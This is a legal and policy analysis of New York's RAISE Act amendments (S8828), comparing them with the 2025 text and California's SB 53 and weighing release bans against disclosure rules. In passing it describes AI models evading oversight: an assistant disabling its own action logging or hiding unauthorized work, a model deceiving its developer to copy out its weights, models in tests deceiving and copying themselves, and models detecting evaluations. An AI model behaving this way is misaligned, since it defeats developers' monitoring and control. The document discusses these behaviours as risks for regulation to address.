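Those rules require companies to describe their practices and report confidentially. The framework must cover how a company reviews a model before "extensive" internal use (the text does not define the word) and how it manages catastrophic risk from any internal use. It must address models that circumvent oversight, such as a research assistant that switches off the logging of its own actions or hides unauthorized work from its supervisors. A company might respond with tighter permissions, a second system that checks the first, or a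 rule that a person must approve certain actions. The text requires the company to explain its method and follow it.

Large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a late-November compliance guide, reports that DFS guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends. On that schedule, the summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

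The summaries could give officials their only regular view of systems that the public cannot use. The 2025 text had nothing like them. But they cover the company's own assessments, and the section does not say how often or how thoroughly a company must carry these out. The company's framework has to settle both. A company whose framework promises a monthly review of internal models must perform the review and summarize it for the state, but if the framework promises only a yearly review, three of the four quarterly filings may contain little.

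### Transparency reports

By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report. The basic version gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of this concerns safety testing, and a smaller developer could fit it on half a page.

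A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may include these summaries in the "system card" or "model card" that companies already tend to publish when they release a model.

The public gains access to the results, which the 2025 text let a company keep private. But the 2026 text drops the duty to keep records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests, and requires a developer to retain only what it has redacted from published documents. In a lawsuit over a misleading summary, the attorney general might therefore have less evidence than the old records would have provided.

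The company may publish the report on the day it releases the model. It does not have to share the results with outsiders before then, and the text does not forbid the release if the results are bad.

### Misleading statements

The 2025 text prohibited false statements only if they were made "knowingly" in or about the required documents. S8828 drops both limits. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. A statement in an interview or advertisement could break this rule. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so a careless falsehood is a violation even if the speaker believed it.

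The amendment made this rule stricter, except that it removed the mention of omissions. Leaving out an important fact can still make a statement misleading, but a company that says nothing on a subject has made no statement.

### Critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to DIGIT within 72 hours. The text lists four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
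- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the item on deception covers a near miss. If criminals steal the weights of a model that can help design pathogens, the developer need not report the theft until it results in an injury, perhaps months later, when the state can do little about the stolen copy. If a model sent its own weights to an outside server, the developer would have to report it if the model had deceived the developer to do so, but probably not if it had used a connection that nobody had closed.

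The new list is wider in one respect, because a loss of control that injures one person counts even if nobody shows that it increased the risk of a disaster. But the text does not define "loss of control", so a company might describe such an event as an ordinary malfunction.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), DIGIT's official page says this notice does not replace the 72-hour report. Reports must include everything the 2025 text required, plus a statement of whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public may also file reports.

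DIGIT may forward the reports to other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who would have received every one directly under the 2025 text. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. From 2028 the office will publish anonymized totals each year. It may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of New York's if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent and they copy the state on their reports.

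### Registration

Only one provision of S8828 forbids a company to develop or release a model. Under it, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who holds, or held in the past five years, a stake of at least 5 percent, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of at least half. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes.

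The filing ensures that the state has a list of the companies it supervises, and DIGIT must publish that list without the contact details. The statement does not cover the model's safety, and the section does not let DIGIT reject a filing because a model is dangerous.

The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and set a deadline of 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register. Under the statute, the office may, after notice and a hearing, impose $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information, plus any fees it owes. A company that ignored the requirement for a year could owe $365,000 in daily penalties, a trivial sum for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

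### The two texts compared

The other breaches a large developer can commit are failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident and failing to comply with its own framework. The attorney general may sue over these for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. For a developer that only just earns enough to count as "large", the maximum first fine is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. As before, private citizens cannot sue under the act.

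| Point | 2025 text | 2026 text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | "Appropriate" safeguards to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Mitigations that the developer chooses, describes and must apply | Standard lost; duty to follow the plan kept |
| Deployment | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No limit based on risk; a transparency report is due by release | Ban lost; report added |
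| Meaning of "deploy" | The developer's own use, and access for third parties | Access for third parties only | Own use lost here; separate rules on it added |
| Who is covered | Developers that trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing | All frontier developers for basic duties; revenue above $500 million for the rest | Spending test lost; revenue test and lighter class added |
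| Test records | Detail sufficient to replicate tests, kept during deployment and five years after | Published summaries of assessments and results | Records lost; summaries added |
| Official access to unredacted plans | On request, for the attorney general and the homeland security division | None in the text; DIGIT may consider rules on sending in frameworks | Lost |
| False statements | Knowing falsehoods or omissions in or about required documents | Material falsehoods about catastrophic risk or compliance, with a good-faith exception | Kept and mostly widened |
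| Incidents | Critical harm, or listed events showing increased risk; 72 hours | Mostly events that have caused harm; 72 hours, and 24 hours for imminent danger | Deadline kept; most near misses lost; 24-hour notice added |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failure to file | Reduced; daily penalty added |
| Injunctions | Available to the attorney general | No clause | Lost from the act |

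Cooley's comparison also lists an independent audit and a whistleblower section among the provisions the amendment removed, but the bill no longer contained either when the legislature voted on it.

### Whether the attorney general could still get an injunction

The absence of an injunction clause matters less if another statute authorizes injunctions. The most likely one is section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law (New York State Senate, *General duties*, 2025). It lets the attorney general, on five days' notice, ask a court to order a business to stop "repeated" illegal acts or "persistent" illegality. The court may also award restitution and damages. *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (Allen and Vacco, 2024) describes this authority as broad and mentions its use against nursing homes, debt relief companies and Donald Trump.

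S8828 leaves this power in place. Its section 1424 preserves "rights or remedies under existing law", in the same words as the 2025 text. Violating the RAISE Act is illegal in the ordinary sense, and section 63(12) does not require the violated statute to mention it.

A company could make two arguments against applying section 63(12). First, another article of the General Business Law, as published on the New York State Senate's website, expressly treats repeated violations as "persistent fraud or illegality" under that section and authorizes injunctions, while S8828 has no such passage. Second, the legislature repealed an injunction clause and did not replace it. The savings clause seems a good reply to both, since a legislature that meant to take away a general power would be unlikely to preserve existing remedies in the same bill.

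The requirement that conduct be repeated or persistent is a more serious limit. In Counsel Stack's *State v. Mohawk Arms Inc* (1975), a trial court refused an injunction because the attorney general had cited a single transaction, over a German helmet. One late incident report might fail for the same reason. But the statute's definition of "repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so a false safety claim to millions of users could qualify. Its definition of "persistent" includes continuing an illegal act, which could cover a company that went on operating without a framework or a registration.

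Section 349 of the General Business Law, which prohibits deceptive business practices, also covers misleading claims. According to the text on the New York State Senate's website, the attorney general may seek an injunction under it against a company that "is about to engage in" such a practice, so a pattern of past violations is not necessary. The office must ordinarily notify the company first. The Executive Law also lets the attorney general accept a company's written promise to stop a violation instead of suing. Breaking the promise is prima facie proof of a violation in a later case.

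The attorney general could probably obtain an injunction against continuing breaches of the 2026 text. The order could require a company to publish or follow its framework, correct a false statement, or register. It could not keep a model off the market merely because the model was too dangerous, since S8828 does not make releasing such a model illegal. The state might still be able to obtain an injunction against a release that broke the company's own framework, if it learned of the breach in time.

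Section 63(12) also allows subpoenas in connection with such a case. Subpoenas could restore some of the access to unredacted plans that the amendment removed, but only after the attorney general had reason to investigate. On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that the office can also use its general powers over fraud and deceptive practices.

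### Where New York differs from California

S8828 copies its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident from SB 53, along with the ten subjects of the framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports "identical". The reports must contain the same information, but the frameworks differ in the wording that the sponsors won in December, and only there. California's text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lacks New York's "in detail" and says "approaches" where New York says "handles". A statement that a company considers outside testing where appropriate might pass in California, but it would be a thin account of how the company handles outside testing, which New York requires. Since a company can publish one framework for both states, New York's wording may in practice set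 the level of detail for both.

The two states' incident-reporting requirements differ only in timing. California gives developers longer, 15 days from discovery, so New York should usually receive the first report of an incident. Both require notice within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger to life. A developer that repeatedly fails to report faces fines of up to $3 million per violation in New York and $1 million in California.

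New York's and California's rules on internal-use summaries differ slightly in who controls the schedule, although Cooley says they match. Both laws set three months as the default. In California, the developer may specify another reasonable schedule and inform the state. In New York, DIGIT has to agree to the change, so a company cannot move to annual summaries on its own.

DIGIT's power to write rules is probably the larger difference in the long run. DIGIT may consider requiring more reporting or publication, including information about what happened after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations to accept a federal reporting standard, but Cooley finds no comparable general rulemaking power in SB 53. New York could therefore require more information about mitigations without another vote in the legislature.

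California's SB 53, however, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, the people most likely to know that a company has failed to report something. Their employer may not retaliate if they report a reasonable belief that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the employer has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. S8828 has no such section, so AI workers in New York must rely on the state's general labor law for protection against dismissal. James invited AI workers in September 2026 to send confidential complaints through her office's portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

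## The case for a legal limit on releasing dangerous models

The sponsors of the 2025 text at first gave little emphasis to its ban on unreasonably risky releases. In a memo accompanying the bill in March 2025, Bores listed four things that AI companies should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), an analysis written that month, added "don't deploy unsafe models" to his list and said it "seems pretty important". The legislature later dropped the audit and whistleblower clauses, which covered two of Bores's four items. By the autumn he was listing the ban among the act's main requirements.

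Bores had worked in technology for almost a decade, mostly at the data company Palantir, and holds a master's degree in computer science. His bill drew on SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He said he had accepted most of the public criticism of that bill and had sent drafts of his own to five or six major AI companies. His memo gave the bill's aim as reducing the chance that AI "intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all". According to Fisher Phillips' *New York poised to enact first of its kind AI safety law*, the memo also cited 2024 tests by the AI evaluator Apollo Research in which models tried to deceive people and copy themselves.

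### Disclosing a danger does not remove it

AI companies already admit that their models could help cause pandemics or escape human control. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, an opinion article from the autumn of 2025, Bores wrote that "merely acknowledging these outcomes does not prevent them". He had made the same argument that spring in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he compared AI developers to tobacco companies that knew their cigarettes caused cancer and oil companies that knew their products were warming the climate. He said a company should not release a model if its own tests showed a risk of critical harm.

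The tobacco companies also hid what they knew, so the comparison supports a disclosure rule as well as a ban. The case for a ban is that disclosure would do less to protect the victims of a dangerous model than it does to protect smokers. A smoker who reads a warning can stop smoking, and Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, similarly said that smokers have some control over their own risk. The people who would die in an engineered epidemic might never have used the model, and reading its developer's safety plan would not protect them. The model's customers could leave in protest, but the risk that a stranger might use it to make a pathogen gives a business that uses it to write software little reason to switch.

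When the Senate passed the bill on 12 June 2025, Gounardes compared AI safety to car safety, asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. A carmaker cannot satisfy the law by announcing that its cars have no seatbelts. But federal vehicle standards specify the equipment and the crash tests, while the 2025 text specified no equivalent safeguards or tests. The analogy therefore supports having a binding minimum better than it supports the open-ended one the sponsors wrote.

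Bores's evidence on pathogens fits the ban better than his evidence on cyberattacks. He cites research in *Science* on how AI models can help non-experts understand how to make dangerous pathogens, and an exercise in which MIT students without science backgrounds used chatbots to identify, in under an hour, viruses that could cause a pandemic and ways to obtain them. The ban covered this kind of harm, although identifying a virus is a long way from growing and releasing it. He also cites Hexstrike-AI, a tool for testing computer defenses. Within hours of its release, people on the dark web were discussing how to attack companies with it. But people would have directed those attacks, and the 2025 text counted an AI-enabled cyberattack as critical harm only if the model acted with no meaningful human intervention.

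### Competition between developers

Bores uses two hypothetical companies to illustrate the pressure on developers to shorten safety testing. Company A tests for six months, while Company B tests for three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. Company A then tests its next model for three months, and later models for two and then one. He says companies are already shortening their evaluations.

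Competition may lead even well-intentioned companies to test their models less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equal companies share a $10 billion market. If both test for six months, each earns $5 billion. If only one cuts its testing to three months, it earns $6.5 billion and its rival earns $3.5 billion. If both cut, each earns $5 billion again. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by cutting its testing, so both cut and end up with the same revenue as before but riskier models. A rule that binds both lets each keep testing without losing customers to the other.

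The 2025 text would have provided only part of such a rule. In the example, a company that cuts testing alone gains $1.5 billion, so a $10 million fine would not deter it, though an injunction that took its model off the market might. The bill also set no minimum testing period. Company B could lawfully have tested for three months if the remaining risk was reasonable. If every company cut its tests, the "industry best practices" that the bill required developers to consider would have declined too.

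Negligence law makes people pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, and a court can find that lack even when the defendant followed common practice in its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, which would have picked up the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A New York court could have applied the same reasoning to AI companies that had all cut their testing.

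The rule would also have had to bind important foreign competitors. The bill applied to foreign developers if their models operated in New York, and Bores said its clause on distilled models was largely a response to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained models had surprised the industry early in 2025. But he acknowledged that the clause would not have covered the DeepSeek model that caused the surprise, because the larger model it had learned from fell below the computing threshold. New York would also have had trouble enforcing an order against a company with no staff or property in the state.

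Bores told Labenz that he did not expect the bill to change behavior. Any board should be comfortable with a policy of not causing 100 deaths, he said, and as far as he could tell no product then on the market posed a risk of that size. The companies had also made similar voluntary commitments under President Biden. This expectation is in tension with his worry that a company two months behind its rivals might skip a test it had promised to run, but both can be true if competitive pressure grows with the models' capabilities. In that case the ban would have burdened companies little in 2025 and mattered most once a model was both very valuable and very dangerous, because voluntary commitments would then be hardest to keep.

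### Acting before anyone is hurt

A negligence suit can usually succeed only after someone has been harmed. That makes it a poor remedy for a disaster, since the victims may be dead and the damage may exceed everything the company owns. Mowshowitz pointed out in *RTFB the RAISE Act* that the 2025 text would have let the attorney general sue over inadequate precautions before any critical harm occurred.

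Bores's precedent for the ban was New York's data security law, which requires companies that hold consumers' data to maintain reasonable security and lets the attorney general sue those that do not. Bores credits this power, and the settlements it has produced, with making New Yorkers' data safer. The comparison is fair because the data security duty also applies before anyone is hurt. But companies must also notify the attorney general of breaches, and a breach often leads to a case. The ban might have worked the same way, with the state usually learning of a dangerous model only after something had gone wrong.

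A legal duty can affect a company's decisions even if nobody sues. Before each release, a company's lawyers would have had to ask whether the remaining risk was reasonable, and an engineer who wanted more time for tests could have cited the law. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #57* that the expected result was a delay while the developer reduced the risk. Labenz hoped the bill would push companies to invest in unsolved problems, such as removing a model's knowledge of virology before release.

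Labenz also asked whether Bores might accept a softer bill that required the plan but did less to enforce what was "reasonable". Bores replied that the bill already reflected many compromises, and that without standards a company could publish a one-sentence plan. In December he and Gounardes agreed to a version close to what Labenz had suggested.

### Whether "unreasonable risk" was too vague

The AI Alliance, an association that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI development, led public opposition to the bill's unreasonable-risk standard. In a letter of 10 June 2025 to the leaders of both houses, the AI Alliance (2025) complained of "untested concepts", such as whether a developer could reasonably foresee and prevent harmful uses of its model. In campaign material after the vote, it called the standard "subjective".

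Neither word describes the law accurately. A subjective test would depend on whether the developer sincerely believed that its model was safe. English judges rejected such a test for negligence in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), after a man's haystack caught fire and burned his neighbor's cottages. He argued that he had used his own best judgment, but the court held him to the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Bores relied on this tradition when he told Labenz that the reasonable person was a well-established legal standard. The phrase that the AI Alliance criticized was also a concession that narrowed developers' responsibility, added in the bill's final print only the day before the Alliance's letter.

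Product law uses similar tests. In *Voss v. Black & Decker* (1983), a case about a circular saw, New York's highest court asked whether a reasonable person who knew of a design defect would conclude that the product's usefulness did not outweigh the risk of selling it. The federal Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers to report products that create an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, so companies already have to judge their own products by almost the same wording.

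These laws come with more guidance than the 2025 text did. A federal commission writes standards under the Consumer Product Safety Act, using records of injuries. New York's SHIELD Act of 2019, one of the data security laws that Bores cites as models, lists the parts of a reasonable security program, such as training employees and assessing risks. Judges in negligence cases can look to many earlier decisions about similar accidents. The 2025 text had no rulemaker and no list of sufficient safeguards, and AI has not yet caused a disaster that courts could learn from.

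Labenz's questions to Bores showed how hard the standard would be to apply. He supposed that a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 deaths. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure federal agencies use, the expected loss is $1 billion. Courts in negligence cases sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, and that comparison would justify spending up to $1 billion to remove the risk. If the true chance were 1 in a million, which no test can distinguish from 1 in 100,000, the justified spending would fall to $100 million.

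Part of the objection therefore still holds. The standard was familiar, but companies could not have known in advance how a court would apply it to a risk that nobody can measure. Bores answered that a more specific rule would go out of date within months. An agency with the power to revise its rules could have dealt with both concerns, but the bill did not create one.

### Judgment in hindsight

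The AI Alliance also wrote in its letter that developers would have to "forecast the future". A developer might release a model after careful tests, and a judge might later find the risk unreasonable because the judge knew the outcome.

The ban's wording gives developers some protection against being judged in hindsight. In the New York State Senate's print, the ban applies if deployment "would create" an unreasonable risk, which directs a court to the risk as it appeared at release. A developer could have used its test records to show what it had reason to believe then. A suit brought before any harm would not have involved hindsight. Doctors and engineers face the same problem in negligence cases, where courts are supposed to judge their decisions by what they knew or should have known at the time.

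The critics were right that the bill did not expressly limit the court to what the developer knew or should have known, and one more sentence could have done so. Bores often described a narrower ban, on models that a company's "own tests" had shown to be too risky, but the legislature did not pass that version. The narrower ban would have removed most of the risk that a court would judge a release in hindsight, but it would also have rewarded companies for testing badly. The stakes were limited, however, because the fine for a first violation could not exceed $10 million. After an actual catastrophe, as Mowshowitz observed, the company would have bigger problems than the fines.

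### Other people's misuse

Under the bill's causation test, misuse by others counted against a developer only if reasonable precautions could have prevented or mitigated it. The test therefore excluded the cases that the AI Alliance objected to in its letter, which said the bill made developers "liable for scenarios they cannot prevent".

Two earlier prints of the bill, the Assembly's first and the New York State Senate's second, were stricter. Both counted crimes that a model committed with "limited" human intervention, which the final text changed to "no meaningful" intervention. They also covered harm that resulted merely from creating a model, while the final text covered only harm from its use, storage or release.

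Victims could not sue under the act either, though they could still sue under ordinary negligence law. The objection therefore fails for companies that run their models on their own servers, because they can watch for misuse and block it, and the test required only reasonable prevention.

### Open models

The objection is much stronger for developers that publish their models' weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on private computers, out of the developer's sight, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. Labenz gave an example of cheap retraining from a project he had contributed to. Researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code for about $25, and the resulting model expressed admiration for Hitler and talked of enslaving humans. The researchers used OpenAI's own service, so the company could in principle have stopped them, but nobody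 can stop a person who has downloaded the weights.

The causation test gives less protection than it seems to for a developer that publishes its model's weights. Keeping the weights private is a security measure that could have prevented the misuse, so a court might have found that publishing them was the developer's mistake. In a letter, the AI Alliance predicted a "de facto ban" on large open models in New York and suggested that developers would forbid New York companies to use their models. Such a prohibition might not have protected developers, because the act applied to any model operating in the state, and a person planning an attack is unlikely to obey a license.

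Bores did not deny that the risk might sometimes rule out open release. He said his bill treated open and closed models alike and left each company to weigh the risks of its own release method. He asked critics whether there was any capability, such as detailed help with a powerful biological weapon, that no one should publish. Anyone who says yes has accepted some limit, and the remaining dispute is where to set it. He also promised to amend the law if it began to shut down open development.

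The prediction of a "de facto ban" was exaggerated for the models available in 2025. Probably only one model had passed the computing threshold by June 2025, and the bill would have prohibited its release only if its remaining risk was unreasonable. The prediction might well have come true for a future model that could give novices real help with a pathogen, unless someone had found a way to make safeguards survive retraining. Supporters would call that the purpose of the law. Opponents would reply that researchers and small companies would lose a tool they could inspect and adapt, in exchange for protection against an attack that might never come. The bill did not specify whether a court should weigh the benefits of being able to inspect and adapt a model.

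### Smaller firms and the threat to leave New York

Investors and trade groups also opposed the bill. Mowshowitz reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against it before the vote. He quotes Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who called it "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz answered that none of those startups would have had any duties, because the act bound only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Bores had estimated in the spring that it would cover fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more.

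In its campaign material, the AI Alliance claimed that the act bound any developer that spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or a model distilled from one. The $5 million minimum applied only to distilled models, and their developers still had to pass the $100 million test. The Alliance also claimed that the act had no exception for research and development, but the definition of "deploy" excluded training, developing and evaluating a model. Its claim about internal use was more accurate, because the act did cover internal use that went beyond those activities.

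The ban could still have hurt startups indirectly. Many small companies build on open models that large developers give away, and fewer of these models would have been available if the ban had discouraged their release. This harm is part of the objection about open models, and its size depends on how many future models would be too dangerous to publish.

The Alliance's letter also predicted that developers would move their work out of New York. Bores replied that Wall Street had not moved to Delaware after the state imposed cybersecurity rules on financial institutions in 2017 and on other businesses in 2019. Those rules are an imperfect guide because they required security programs and did not forbid companies to sell a product. Moving offices could have exempted only the models that a company used internally, so the threat to leave was most credible for research staff.

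Finally, the Alliance called computing power a poor measure of danger, since smaller models were already competing with the largest ones. That criticism is sound, but it doesn't count against limiting dangerous releases. A test of what a model can do would have covered more of the dangerous models, and it might also have covered the smaller companies that the critics said they wanted to protect.

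## The case for disclosure first, and for a single national rule

People who defend the 2026 text, or who want no state law on frontier models at all, rely on two separate arguments. The first is that nobody yet knows which mitigations are good enough, so a state should require developers to disclose their methods, then learn from what they publish. The second is that one rule from Congress is better than many from the states. A person can accept either argument without the other. Hochul wanted New York to have a disclosure law partly because Washington had not passed one. The main House bill on frontier models would displace state disclosure laws, but it would also let a federal official halt a model, which New York's law does not allow.

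### A benchmark shared with California

When Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she said it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The advantage of a shared benchmark is mostly practical, since a company usually releases the same model in New York and California on the same day and can publish one set of documents for both.

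This reasoning is strongest for forms and definitions, where differences between states cost money and protect nobody. It is a weaker reason for dropping the ban on risky releases. California's law did not require anyone to release a model, so a developer could have obeyed both states by meeting New York's stricter rule. The ban would, however, have given a New York court great influence over a product sold nationwide, which is an argument for a federal rule.

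Hochul also accepted some additions to California's SB 53, so she did not treat that law as an upper limit on every point. In the same announcement, Bores said the act went beyond SB 53 "in significant ways" and prepared for more disclosure, learning and legislation. He was describing disclosure as a first stage, as its more careful defenders do.

Anthropic, one of the large developers, endorsed California's SB 53 before Newsom signed it. The federal bill it circulated a year later went further, adding outside evaluators and a way to suspend a model. But that bill would also override some state laws, limiting how far states could go beyond SB 53 on their own. Other companies may also accept more than disclosure. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley in Congress, said in September 2026 that third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety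 advocates (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### The evidence dilemma

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice on governing AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented its conclusions on 17 June 2025, five days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. The group took no side on any bill. The report mentioned New York's as one that would require annual third-party audits, but the legislature had already removed that clause.

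The group started from what an international panel of scientists had called the "evidence dilemma." A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. The evidence is already clear for harms such as scams, fake sexual images and biased outputs. In 2025 it was still incomplete for biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, the kinds of harm the RAISE Act covers. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, and others thought they could arrive within months.

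Under the 2025 text, whether a release was legal would have depended heavily on testing methods that Bommasani and colleagues describe as "nascent and ad hoc", without common standards for measuring how much a model adds to what a person can do. They also report that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a test may understate the risk a model would pose after release.

In response, the group recommended policies that would produce evidence. Developers would publish information about their safety practices and tests. Outside evaluators and whistleblowers would get legal protection. Officials would collect reports of harm from models in use. The group also asked policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

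New York's legislature adopted much of this reasoning in the findings that open S8828, which repeat several of the group's principles almost word for word, probably by way of SB 53. The legislature found that "a robust and transparent evidence environment" helps policymakers protect consumers while drawing on the industry's expertise. It also found that more information about frontier models would increase public trust, and that incident reports help officials monitor models after release. It justified making disclosure compulsory by saying that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them publish enough.

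The legislature left out the group's other main idea, that someone should check what companies disclose. The group had recommended transparency "as part of a trust-but-verify approach", but the corresponding finding in S8828 ends just before those words. The findings also omit the group's next principle, on whistleblowers and third-party evaluations. S8828 requires neither, so the group's advice supports only part of what New York did.

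### Whether a safety standard would be premature or empty

One argument against any legal standard of safety, at least for now, is that the evidence is uncertain. If the legislature had written a specific standard in 2025, it might have required a filter on questions about pathogens and set a maximum score on a test of dangerous knowledge. People might soon have found ways around the filter. The test might have measured success on multiple-choice questions, which Bommasani and colleagues warn can be a poor guide to what a model does in use. Companies would still have built their systems around the rule, making it harder to change.

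On this argument, a specific standard would be premature. A general standard such as "unreasonable risk" would not have gone out of date, but judges and legislators could not have said which mitigations satisfied it.

Requiring disclosure first is supposed to help regulators write a good standard later. Each large developer publishes the threshold at which it considers a model dangerous and the mitigations it then applies. Officials, researchers and competitors compare these plans, and incident reports show which mitigations failed. After a few years, a regulator could write a standard based on practices that have worked. S8828 partly provides for this last step by requiring DIGIT's annual report to the governor and legislative leaders to include, from 2028, any changes to the act that the office recommends.

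A general standard still has some content, because a court can recognize a very bad decision without knowing the best possible filter. If a developer's own tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer released it with no protection, most judges would probably call that risk unreasonable. Under S8828, the release would be legal if the developer's framework allowed it.

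The California group's own evidence also makes waiting look risky. Its members wrote that signs of danger from weapons assistance and loss of control had grown between their March 2025 draft and their final version in June. OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. If the evidence can change that much in three months, a state that waits until 2028 for its first official recommendations may always be behind the evidence.

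The group also thought that a government can act to prevent a harm before seeing it happen. Its members point out that we can predict a nuclear weapon would cause great damage without watching one explode. They cite pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as examples of governance that supported both innovation and public trust. All three involve rules about conduct, though regulators in those fields had many past accidents to study.

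The best reply to the evidence-first argument is that S8828 will not collect very good evidence. Disclosures are useful evidence only if outsiders can compare and check them. The legislature called for "standardized" disclosures in its findings, but each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, so two companies may use the same word for different levels of danger. The state will also learn of few near misses. The 2025 text would have produced better evidence in some respects, through its test records and its wider duty to report incidents. Anyone who favors disclosure because it generates evidence therefore has good reason to want a stronger disclosure law than New York's.

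### The argument for one national rule

Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues that different state laws make it hard to operate nationwide. He told a panel on 1 December 2026 that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also warned that states might define AI products differently, and that small businesses would have the most trouble keeping up.

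CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws, would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

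Schruers's examples and these totals have little to do with the RAISE Act. Its main duties apply only to very large companies, and most of its definitions match California's. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois differ somewhat, and only Illinois requires independent audits. But a company that can train a frontier model can afford to comply with three similar laws.

A state legislator who opposes broad preemption makes a better argument. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, told the same panel that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. An epidemic, for example, could spread beyond New York. Federal agencies also know far more than any state office about weapons and foreign attackers, and they can use classified information to judge how much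 a model would help an attacker. Fiefia has nevertheless proposed a Utah law that would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. In his view, states have stepped in because Congress has not acted.

### Attempts to block state laws without replacing them

Congress first considered a plain moratorium, a provision in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, later shortened to five in a compromise. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In December supporters tried to put a moratorium into the annual defense bill and failed again. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chaired a House task force on AI, said at the time that he was open to preemption and considered a patchwork of state laws "not ideal," but that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing," as Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls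 for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) reports.

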